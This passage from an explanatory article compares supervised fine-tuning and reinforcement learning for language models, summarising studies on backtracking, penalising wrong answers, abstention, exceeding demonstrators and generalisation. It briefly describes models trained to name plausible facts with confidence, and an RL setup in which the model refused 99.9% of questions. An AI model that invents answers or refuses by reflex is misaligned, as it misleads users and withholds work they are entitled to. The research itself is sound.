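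Wrong answers are therefore not logically necessary. But this isn't a practical replacement for SFT, because a language model has far too many possible parameter settings to keep a weight for each.

### A proof about backtracking

A demonstration that goes straight to the solution doesn't show a model what to do after a wrong turn. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that this omission can put a model at a severe disadvantage. They treat reasoning as a walk through a graph. The start leads to a fork with $W$ branches, each with $K$ stages. The model crosses a stage by taking any one of $L$ parallel edges, and a single edge links each stage to the next. The target is at the end of one branch. The model chooses each move based only on its current edge and direction, and pretraining has taught it to choose at random.

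SFT trains the model on shortest paths from the start to the ends of the branches. The model learns to keep going forward, but because these paths contain no backward moves, its choices when heading back stay random. Suppose $L = 5$ and the model has reached the end of a wrong branch. To get back through one stage, it must pick one of the five backward edges out of six options, then the only backward edge out of another six. It has a 5/36 chance, or about 14%, of doing both. If it fails, it turns around and goes all the way to the end again. About one attempt in 370 gets back through three stages, and about one in 7 trillion gets back through 15.

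In RL, the model's own walks continue until they reach the target, and each step reduces the reward. The model gets more reward by leaving a dead end quickly, so it learns to keep going back until it reaches the fork. Its search time grows in proportion to $WK$, compared with $WL^K$ after SFT. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 stages and $L = 5$, the RL-trained model took 900 steps on average.

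The assumptions make SFT look worse than it would be in practice. The model's choices don't depend on the target given in the prompt, so demonstrations can't teach it to choose the right branch. Unlike a language model, it also has separate parameters for each move, so learning to go forward can't affect how it goes back. A simple program that blocks repeated moves would reduce the gap from exponential to a factor of $L$.

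Every RL walk in the proof eventually reaches the target, so the model learns from wasted steps rather than wrong answers. Wei and Kim also show that SFT works if the demonstrations are the RL-trained model's own walks, including the dead ends. The search time is then again proportional to $WK$. In their model, SFT fails when the demonstrations are shortest paths, but imitation itself can succeed.

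### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how much a model can learn from penalties alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. They trained one version only to make its correct rollouts more likely, and another only to make its wrong rollouts less likely. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved on a single try and at least once in 256 tries.

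| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong rollouts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, training only with penalties for wrong answers produced nearly all of GRPO's gain when the model had a single try at each problem. It also kept the model's answers varied, while training only with rewards for correct answers left the model worse at 256 tries than it was before training. This fits the three-answer example, where reinforcing one correct answer suppresses the other correct one. The AIME results at 256 tries are less informative because the test has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem.

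Zhu and colleagues got the best balance by training on both correct and wrong rollouts but giving the correct ones a tenth of the usual weight. The resulting model scored 76.6% and 96.7% on MATH. They also found that training on wrong rollouts alone for hundreds of steps made the model worse.

Penalizing wrong answers works only if the model already has a reasonable chance of producing a right one. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics and on a set of logic puzzles called SynLogic. On a 500-problem version of MATH, the model rose from 40.8% to 68.7% when trained on wrong rollouts only, 70.3% on correct rollouts only and 71.0% on both. On SynLogic, it started at 1.5% and stayed there with wrong rollouts only, but reached 24.8% with correct ones and 42.6% with both. When nearly all of a model's likely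 answers are wrong, penalizing one mostly makes other wrong answers more likely. But the combination did far better than correct rollouts alone, so penalties were useful once rewards had made right answers more likely.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also found that models need both correct and wrong rollouts. Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess answers without working them out when trained only on correct rollouts, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Math did best on validation problems when correct rollouts had half the weight of wrong ones.

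All these experiments compare versions of RL, and their "correct only" versions were trained on the model's own answers. They show that penalizing wrong answers adds something to rewarding correct ones, but they don't measure how much of the gap between RL and SFT on someone else's demonstrations comes from SFT's lack of penalties.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on them. They then had the fine-tuned models solve the same problems and trained on the correct solutions. This was as effective as doubling the number of synthetic problems. Part of the benefit came from having several solutions per problem, but even with one solution per problem, the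 models' own solutions were better training data than those from GPT-4 and Gemini.

Adding more of these solutions stopped improving performance on GSM8K and eventually reduced it. The check covered only the final answer, so solutions with irrelevant or mistaken steps passed, and the model learned those steps too. When Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted such steps, the model performed worse than it did after SFT on the original data.

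They next trained on wrong solutions too, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones did no better than SFT. Like GRPO, this pairing penalizes the correct steps in a wrong solution along with the wrong step.

To find the bad step in each wrong solution, the researchers cut the solution off after every step, had the model finish it several times from there, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They ended the rejected example at the step after which the model succeeded least often. This method was as effective as having eight times as many synthetic problems for SFT. However, locating the bad steps takes many extra samples, and the gain comes from information about where solutions fail as well as the fact that they fail.

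### A demonstrator doesn't know what the model knows

John Schulman of OpenAI, who led the development of PPO, gave another reason for RL in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. Goldberg wrote up and extended the argument.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers can teach a model to guess when it must answer from memory. Suppose a demonstration correctly gives the birthplace of a minor poet. If the model already has this fact, SFT teaches the model to use it. If it doesn't, SFT may make it memorize the fact, which is harmless, but the more general lesson is to name a plausible town with confidence. Conversely, a demonstration that says "I don't know" can teach a model that has the fact to withhold it. The demonstrator can't avoid either mistake without knowing which facts the model has. The same problem arises when one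 model is trained on another's answers, since the two have different knowledge.

In RL, the model is scored on its own answers, so invented answers tend to score poorly. Whether this teaches it to admit ignorance depends on the reward. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer loses $c$ points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three. RL also can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg suggests starting with some SFT.

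Goldberg concludes that truthful answers require RL, by which he means any training that uses an external score. The evidence at the time didn't clearly support him. A reader pointed out under his post that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models made things up less often than the RL-trained ones. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Goldberg's argument shows that demonstrations can teach a model to guess, but how often they do has to be measured.

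### Demonstrations of errors and ignorance

SFT demonstrations can contain mistakes, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes several ways to include them. A stronger model can correct a wrong solution, and the student can train on the corrected version. Developers can also label wrong solutions as wrong, so that the model learns what they look like without learning to produce them by default. Models learn more from near misses than from random errors. Some successful SFT data, such as that in Hou and colleagues' experiment, includes uncorrected wrong answers.

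Developers can also test what a model knows before writing its demonstrations. *KARL* (2026) describes a method called R-Tuning, which samples several answers to each question and replaces the demonstration with "I don't know" where the model seems unsure. This answers Schulman's objection in principle, but developers have to repeat the process for every model.

It is less clear how well the lesson carries over to new questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports an experiment that trained models to refuse questions they had answered with invented facts. The models then refused only 28% of questions where their errors were based on real associations, such as giving the city where a person worked as their birthplace. The rate was still only 33% after training on errors of that kind.

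RL doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) compares the two methods on models that search for information before answering. Models trained using SFT with added examples of refusal refused only 10–13% of the time, while RL with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for refusing made the model refuse 99.9% of the time.

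## Can a model trained on demonstrations become better than its demonstrator?

A model can become better than the people or models it imitates. Its most likely answer can leave out mistakes that only a few of them make, and it can combine what different demonstrators know. It can also imitate only the best of many attempts, and how much it can improve then depends on how well the judge selects them. But if most demonstrators make the same mistake and the judge misses it, the model will probably learn it too.

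### The ceiling argument

A perfect imitator gives the same answers as its demonstrator with the same probabilities, so it gets the same average score. Verma (2026) draws the usual conclusion in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that an imitator "can, at best, become as good as the demonstrator". In one of the book's examples, a model fine-tuned on thousands of expert searches ran one search on a real question, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned what searching looks like, but not when a second search is worthwhile.

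Scores don't have this limit. They can teach a model to meet a standard that the judge can't demonstrate, because people can often judge work that they couldn't produce. For example, most diners can recognize a good meal that they couldn't have cooked.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed how a demonstrator's ability limits an imitator in *Against mimicry*, an early essay about a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. One objection to this approach is that the user may be bad at the task. For instance, robots already did things that a person steering them by hand would find very difficult. Christiano thought this problem was solvable. The user could demonstrate the task with help from one AI, and the next AI could imitate the two of them together. This would raise the limit on the imitator's performance without removing it.

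He was more worried about imitators that can't match their demonstrator. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. The person never takes ten seconds, so the reverse KL divergence from the robot to the person is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks. The divergence is only about 3 if the robot always knocks them over, so the robot minimizes it by failing every time.

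In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano concludes that imitation can teach an AI only what it and the human can both do in the same way. The AI can therefore end up less capable than the human and less capable than it could otherwise be. For example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl, the AI won't learn to move at all.

A model that can't become better than its demonstrator could be safer. The copycat was appealing because it would never do anything its user wouldn't do, although Christiano decided that real imitators don't guarantee this. Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more optimistic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction.

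### When the likeliest answer beats every demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when the ceiling holds. They say that a model transcends its demonstrators if its average reward is higher than that of the best one. In their setup, $k$ demonstrators answer the same kinds of prompts, and one of them, chosen at random, answers each prompt. A model with unlimited data and capacity then learns the average of their policies, $\bar\pi$. Its expected reward is

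$$J(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i J(\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy of demonstrator $i$. If three demonstrators score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the model scores 0.5. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so plain sampling from the model never beats the best demonstrator.

But software usually applies a temperature, $\tau$, to the probabilities before sampling. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

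Suppose a demonstrator picks the right chess move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. A model that imitates the demonstrator perfectly also picks the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Because the right move is the most likely one, lowering the temperature to 0 makes the model pick it every time. Now suppose the demonstrator still picks the right move 40% of the time but makes the same wrong move the other 60%. Lowering the temperature to 0 then makes the model pick the wrong move every time.

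| Temperature | Score if the errors are spread over three moves | Score if the errors are all the same move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues prove the general result by taking this limit. As the temperature falls, the model's average reward approaches that of always giving the most likely answer. Sampling therefore beats the best demonstrator at every temperature below some threshold if and only if always giving the most likely answer does.

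With a single demonstrator, the gain comes entirely from consistency. The chess player in the example would also score 1 by always choosing their favorite move. If the demonstrator is a language model, developers can get the same gain by lowering its temperature, without training a student.

A model can gain more than this from a group of demonstrators. Suppose two demonstrators each pick the right move 45% of the time, but otherwise one moves the queen and the other moves a rook. Each one's most frequent move is wrong. A model trained equally on both learns their average, which gives the right move a probability of 45% and each wrong move 27.5%, so the model's most likely move is right. Choosing that move is in effect taking a vote among the demonstrators, which works if they tend to make different mistakes.

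Averaging demonstrators with different specialties can also cancel out their errors. Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions, and otherwise choose at random among 20 moves. Each player picks the best move 14.5% of the time. In every position, averaging their choices gives the best move a probability of 14.5% and each other move 4.5%, so the most likely move is always the best one.

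### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three small transformers called ChessFormers, with 50 million parameters each, on games from the website Lichess. The first model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, the second's from players up to 1300 and the third's from players up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game and were not given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

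At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. Voting should have this effect if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and blunder at different moments.

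The researchers suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't improve because those players' moves were less varied. They found less variety in its training games, but could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of a game. They also didn't compare games that differed in variety but came from equally skilled players. A small model that isn't given the board position may also be unable to play much above 1500 whatever games it's trained on, since none of the three models got far past that rating.

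Better demonstrations can raise a model's level much further. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a later chess model that was also trained only by prediction. It scored 89% over 200 games against the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500, equivalent to a lead of about 363 rating points. According to the paper, a large gap was expected because of the ChessFormer's training data, although the two models also differ in design.

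Voting removes errors, but Zhang and colleagues don't present this as evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Combining what different people know

People often share misconceptions, so a vote can give the wrong answer. But they also tend to write more about subjects they understand, and this can help a model even at a temperature of 1. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes every demonstrator is equally likely to answer any prompt.

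Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 50%. If 90% of the training answers about each field come from that field's expert, a model that imitates both will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "skill selection" and call voting "skill denoising". To test both, they invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could already know its facts. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world.

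In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had random wrong beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When sampled at a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. In the selection experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

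Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model can answer questions that none of its demonstrators could. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, but neither could say where the company's founder was born. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert knew. It answered 34% of new questions that required combining facts, compared with 20% for a method that guesses from how often words occur together. When it first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the founder's name, it answered more than 60%. It then only had to recall, one at a time, two facts that experts had written about.

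This is a gain over every demonstrator, but all the underlying facts were in the demonstrations. The paper's framework does not cover the discovery of entirely new skills.

### Imitating the best of many attempts

A model can also go beyond its demonstrations by producing its own answers and imitating only the good ones. Suppose it solves a problem in one attempt out of five. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. If an automatic check picks out a correct one, the model and the check together form a demonstrator that succeeds 83% of the time. The model can then learn to imitate this demonstrator, and the process can repeat with the improved model.

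In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this method to teach reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ten worked examples of reasoning about everyday questions. The model then wrote reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset. The researchers kept the attempts with correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the new model to write the next round of attempts.

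The final model scored 72.5%. GPT-J scored about 37% with worked examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning, and 60% after fine-tuning to give answers without reasoning. A model 30 times larger scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers.

People demonstrated reasoning only in the ten examples. The new information came from the answer key, which determined what the model imitated. The key could be used to check only the answers, so with five options per question, some poor reasoning would have passed by luck.

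Another weakness of the loop is that problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data. To address this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each failed question and asked it to write reasoning that led there. They then added the question and reasoning to the training data without the hint. In effect, they used the answer key to help write demonstrations as well as to select them.

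The method resembles expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Their demonstrator was a search program that simulated 10,000 games to choose each move. A neural network trained to imitate the program only matched it, winning 87 of their 162 games, as the ceiling argument predicts.

But the researchers then used the network to guide the search toward promising moves. The guided search won 97% of its games against the original, while doubling the number of simulated games gave a win rate of only 56%. A new network could then imitate the stronger search, guide it in turn, and so on. The final program started without any human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former computer Hex champion. Each round trained the network by imitation, but the new information came from the rules of Hex and the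 results of simulated games.

### The judge sets the new ceiling

If the judge supplies the new information, a worse judge should produce a smaller gain from the same model. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 111 example video game projects, then had it write more, using either a strict or a lenient filter as the judge. The strict filter kept only projects that launched without errors. The lenient filter checked only that the game engine could open the project, and accepted 887 of the model's 888 attempts. The researchers then trained models on the original examples plus 67 additional projects, and tested them on kinds of game that weren't in the training data.

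| Additional training data | Share of new projects that launched |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| The model's own projects, strict filter | 13.6% |
| The model's own projects, lenient filter | 8.6% |
| Copies of the original examples | 5.6% |

The amount of data and the training method were the same for both filters, so the difference must come from which projects each one let through. After two more rounds with the strict filter, 42.2% of projects launched. A game that launches may still be bad, but the share that both launched and followed the design brief, according to a separate AI judge, rose from 5.0% to 14.4%.

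When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on programming problems, the gain from training a model on its own solutions was proportional to the share that were correct. Training on 1,300 solutions raised the model's success rate by 7.4 percentage points when all were correct, 3.6 points when half were and 1.9 points when a quarter were. Hiding three-quarters of the correct solutions from the filter made almost no difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. A filter can therefore miss many correct solutions as long as it rejects the incorrect ones.

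Repeated selection also teaches the model the judge's mistakes. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple statistical model that repeatedly retrains on its own outputs after a judge has filtered them, and proves that the model's estimate converges to the judge's. A biased judge can therefore improve a model at first and make it worse later. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the judge's estimate is 12, and the model's initial estimate is 6. The model may get close to 10 along the way, but it will end up at 12.

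A model can improve by training on its own outputs if a judge filters them first. In an experiment with handwritten digits, an image generator trained on 500 real images produced much clearer digits after 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered images. Without the filter, its images deteriorated badly.

### Summaries that people preferred to the human ones

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gave an early example of a language model surpassing its demonstrators. The researchers trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, with summaries written by Reddit users as the demonstrations. They used RL with a reward model built from human comparisons, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT. People preferred the model's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of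 Summarization* (2022). They also preferred them to summaries from much larger models trained only by SFT.

Reddit users don't write these summaries as carefully as a paid editor would, so the demonstrations were fairly easy to improve on. The experiment shows that human judgments contained information the demonstrations lacked, but not that using this information requires RL.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tried SFT instead. People commented on 100 of a model's summaries, the model used the comments to write improved versions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best of these. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. When the model was fine-tuned on its first attempts instead, the figure was 44%. SFT on the improved summaries therefore produced summaries that roughly matched the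 human ones but didn't clearly beat them.

### Strong students of weak teachers

A student may also outperform its teacher because it starts with more knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With ordinary fine-tuning, strong students outperformed their weak teachers but fell well short of what they could do with correct labels. When the researchers added a term to the loss that favored the student's confident predictions over the teacher's labels, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

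Zhang, Zhu and colleagues see this as part of the same broad pattern as their chess result. But GPT-4 had learned a great deal in pretraining that its teacher had not. Weak labels can show such a student which task to do, and it can then use what it learned in pretraining to do it. However, if the teacher's errors follow a pattern the student can predict, the student may learn them too.

A model can even improve by learning from a teacher no stronger than itself. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-30B-Instruct write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on these solutions without checking whether any were correct. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%.

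The researchers explain this as a more selective form of noise removal. At some points in a program only one token is right, while at others several are reasonable because they begin different solutions. Lowering the temperature reduces both errors and variety, and changing the temperature of the original model never raised its score above 43.5%. The training solutions came from a sampler that excluded the least likely tokens. Fine-tuning on them made the model less likely to write a wrong token where only one was right, while preserving the choice between different solutions. The share of hard problems it solved at least once in five tries rose from 31.1% to 54.1%.

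No judge supplied new information here, so the model must already have been able to solve these problems. Training a model on its own outputs can also make it worse, as it did in the Thinking Machines experiment with Qwen3-32B.

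## Where does the claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes come from?

The claim's wording comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In its experiments, RL improved a model's performance on altered versions of a task, while more SFT made it worse. Later studies found similar differences after training on mathematics, legal translation and tasks that combine several steps. SFT clearly can fail this way, but several of RL's gains were small, and the SFT models usually learned from one narrow kind of demonstration.

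### A card game and a navigation task

Chu and colleagues designed their tests so that one rule could change while the rest of the task stayed the same. The prompt always stated the current rule, so a model that had learned to read and apply that rule should have handled the change.

The first task, GeneralPoints, is a card game. The model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, a hand with an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king can be solved with 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different equation, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

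The second task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model follows written directions to a destination, choosing one action at a time. In training, it turns by naming one of eight compass directions, such as "northwest". In the test, it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" instead. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, to answer in the required format. From there, they ran either more SFT or RL with PPO, with equal computation for each. In RL, a program scored every answer. For example, a correct equation earned 5 points, and a valid equation with the wrong total lost 1. If an answer failed, the program reported this and the model tried again, with up to five attempts per hand of cards and two per navigation step.

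### What happened when the task changed

The table shows the share of card games won, the share of correct navigation steps when the commands changed, and the share of whole routes completed when the city changed.

| Change between training and test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
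| Turn commands, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Turn commands, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Color of the cards, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved performance in all six tests, while SFT reduced it. But when the card values changed, RL gained only 3.5 points in text and 3.0 with images, and the RL-trained model still lost about 85% of its games. Most of the gap between the methods came from SFT's decline. RL's gain in text navigation was more useful. It raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, which would raise the share of ten-step routes completed from about 12% to about 42% if errors are independent. With images and changed commands, neither the RL-trained nor the SFT-trained model completed more than 1% of routes.

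SFT's fall in text navigation, from 80.8% to 1.3%, looks like a failure to switch vocabulary. A typical instruction is to turn right to face northwest, which contains both the new command, "right", and the old one, "northwest". In one failure that Chu and colleagues show, the model identified the correct instruction but answered "northwest", though the prompt allowed only "left", "right" and their "slightly" versions. They report that such errors became more frequent as SFT continued. The model did not keep to the permitted commands, but it may still have identified the correct direction.

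The card game's test prompt, as shown in the paper's appendix, gives jacks, queens and kings the values 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the output format still counts them as 10. If the prompts used in the tests contained the same contradiction, it could have lowered every model's score.

RL's largest gains came when only the images changed. In the card game, the model was trained on clubs and spades, then tested on hearts and diamonds. In the navigation task, it was trained on routes in New York, then tested on 18 routes across nine cities. RL raised the number of completed routes from 3 to 14, or 78%, well above the previous best result of 44%. SFT lowered the number by only one route, from 3 to 2.

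RL also made the model better at recognizing cards, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues describe the improvement as a byproduct of rewarding correct outcomes. But the reward for the image version also subtracted 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so RL trained this skill directly. SFT struggled with the image version even under the training rule. No SFT run kept improving beyond a 30% success rate in a search over learning rates and which parts of the model to train. SFT's poor results with new card values therefore partly reflect a failure to learn the original game.

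### What RL needed in order to work

Much of RL's gain in the text card game depended on letting the model attempt each hand more than once. With the same amount of compute, RL improved performance under the new card values by 5.99 percentage points when the model had ten attempts per hand, 2.99 with five and 2.15 with three. With one attempt, the setting closest to SFT training, the gain was only 0.48 points.

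RL also needed the earlier round of SFT. Without it, the model gave long, rambling replies, and in one case began writing a Python program instead of an equation. The checker couldn't find an answer to reward, and every run failed. Chu and colleagues note that this depends on the base model, since DeepSeek had trained a different base model with RL and no prior SFT.

Too much SFT before RL was also a problem. In another run of the image version of the navigation task, RL started from a model that had trained on compass directions for so long that it got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new commands. Its performance on them didn't recover, because RL used compass directions throughout and never rewarded the model for following the other commands. In the successful run with images, the starting model already got 35.7% of steps right with commands it hadn't practiced. RL seems to have kept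 and improved this ability, while further SFT destroyed it.

### Differences besides the objective

The comparison was between SFT followed by RL and SFT followed by more SFT, and the second stages differed in more than their objectives. In RL, the model trained on prompts that included its own failed attempts and the checker's messages, while the SFT demonstrations were single prompts with perfect answers. The tests allowed models to retry after a mistake, which only the RL model had practiced.

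Chu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by running SFT on card games that included errors and checker messages. Performance under the new card values still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself, not its data. That conclusion goes too far, because the demonstrations still used only one set of card values. A model could imitate them perfectly while ignoring the sentence that states the rule. The rule didn't vary in RL either, so the lack of variation alone can't explain why the two methods differed. But SFT on varied prompts might still teach a model to read the rule, a possibility that later replications tested.

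The paper also gave SFT and RL equal computation, which meant SFT trained on about three times as many tokens. By the paper's formula, RL uses about three times as much computation per training token because it has to generate rollouts. SFT's scores on changed tasks fell as training continued, so stopping it earlier would have narrowed the gap. Ren and colleagues add that the demonstrations contained no long chain of thought.

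### Does training on mathematics help with other subjects?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Huan, Li and colleagues, added support for the claim in a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 math problems and tested it on other subjects. For SFT, they used solutions with full reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

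| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
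| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on mathematics did carry over to science and planning, where it performed about as well as RL. It fell behind in programming and in tasks that need little reasoning. Some of these losses may come more from the form of the answers than from their content. Guessing on HaluEval's yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right, so the SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that it rarely answered in the expected form. The model also became more likely to use words from its mathematical reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", when asked to write a resignation email.

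On instruction following, RL gained less than one point, so the gap between RL and SFT there comes almost entirely from SFT damaging an ability the model already had. The training data also differed in source and quantity. RL used 16 of the model's own rollouts per problem, while SFT used another model's solutions. Hou and colleagues later corrected a similar imbalance in quantity.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models. They measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain on another group of tasks by the average relative gain on mathematics. A negative value means performance on the other tasks got worse as mathematics improved. In their main comparison, all nine SFT models had negative values for tasks that need little reasoning, while four of the five RL models had positive values.

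This survey favors RL because the models had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that already followed instructions, so they had general skills to lose, while all five RL models started from base models, which had more room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two versions of General-Reasoner, both built on Qwen3-14B-Base with a dataset of 232,000 examples. The SFT version scored −57 and the RL version +39, so the difference remains when the starting model is the same.

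The index is unreliable when the gain on mathematics is small. One SFT model in the controlled experiment, trained on shorter solutions, improved only slightly at mathematics. Its index for other reasoning tasks was 742, compared with 80 for the RL model, even though the RL model scored higher on three of the four tests.

### The same experiment on smaller models

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) repeated the controlled experiment with the same mathematics problems and two smaller models. On CommonsenseQA's five-option questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after RL, so RL only preserved what this model could already do. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% before training, 19.6% after SFT and 50.5% after RL.

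The smaller model started at the level of random guessing, and mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it much about everyday life, so RL may have helped it use knowledge it already had. Shi and colleagues used a crosscoder to look for evidence of this inside the models. A crosscoder describes the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features. On questions that the four-billion-parameter model got right only after RL, they found 50 features that were more active after RL than before.

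Switching these features off made the RL model fail between 14% and 46% of such questions, depending on the test. Boosting them in the base model made it answer between 21% and 38% correctly. This supports the idea that the base model already had some of the knowledge, but the results exaggerate the features' importance. The researchers had chosen questions that the RL model always got right and the base model always got wrong, so any interference could only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's.

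### Legal translation

RL also did better than SFT at translating Swiss legal texts in *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models on about 18,000 sentence pairs. One form of SFT used only the translations, and another added reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. RL rewarded answers for having the right format and for scoring well on ChrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with the reference translation in short character sequences.

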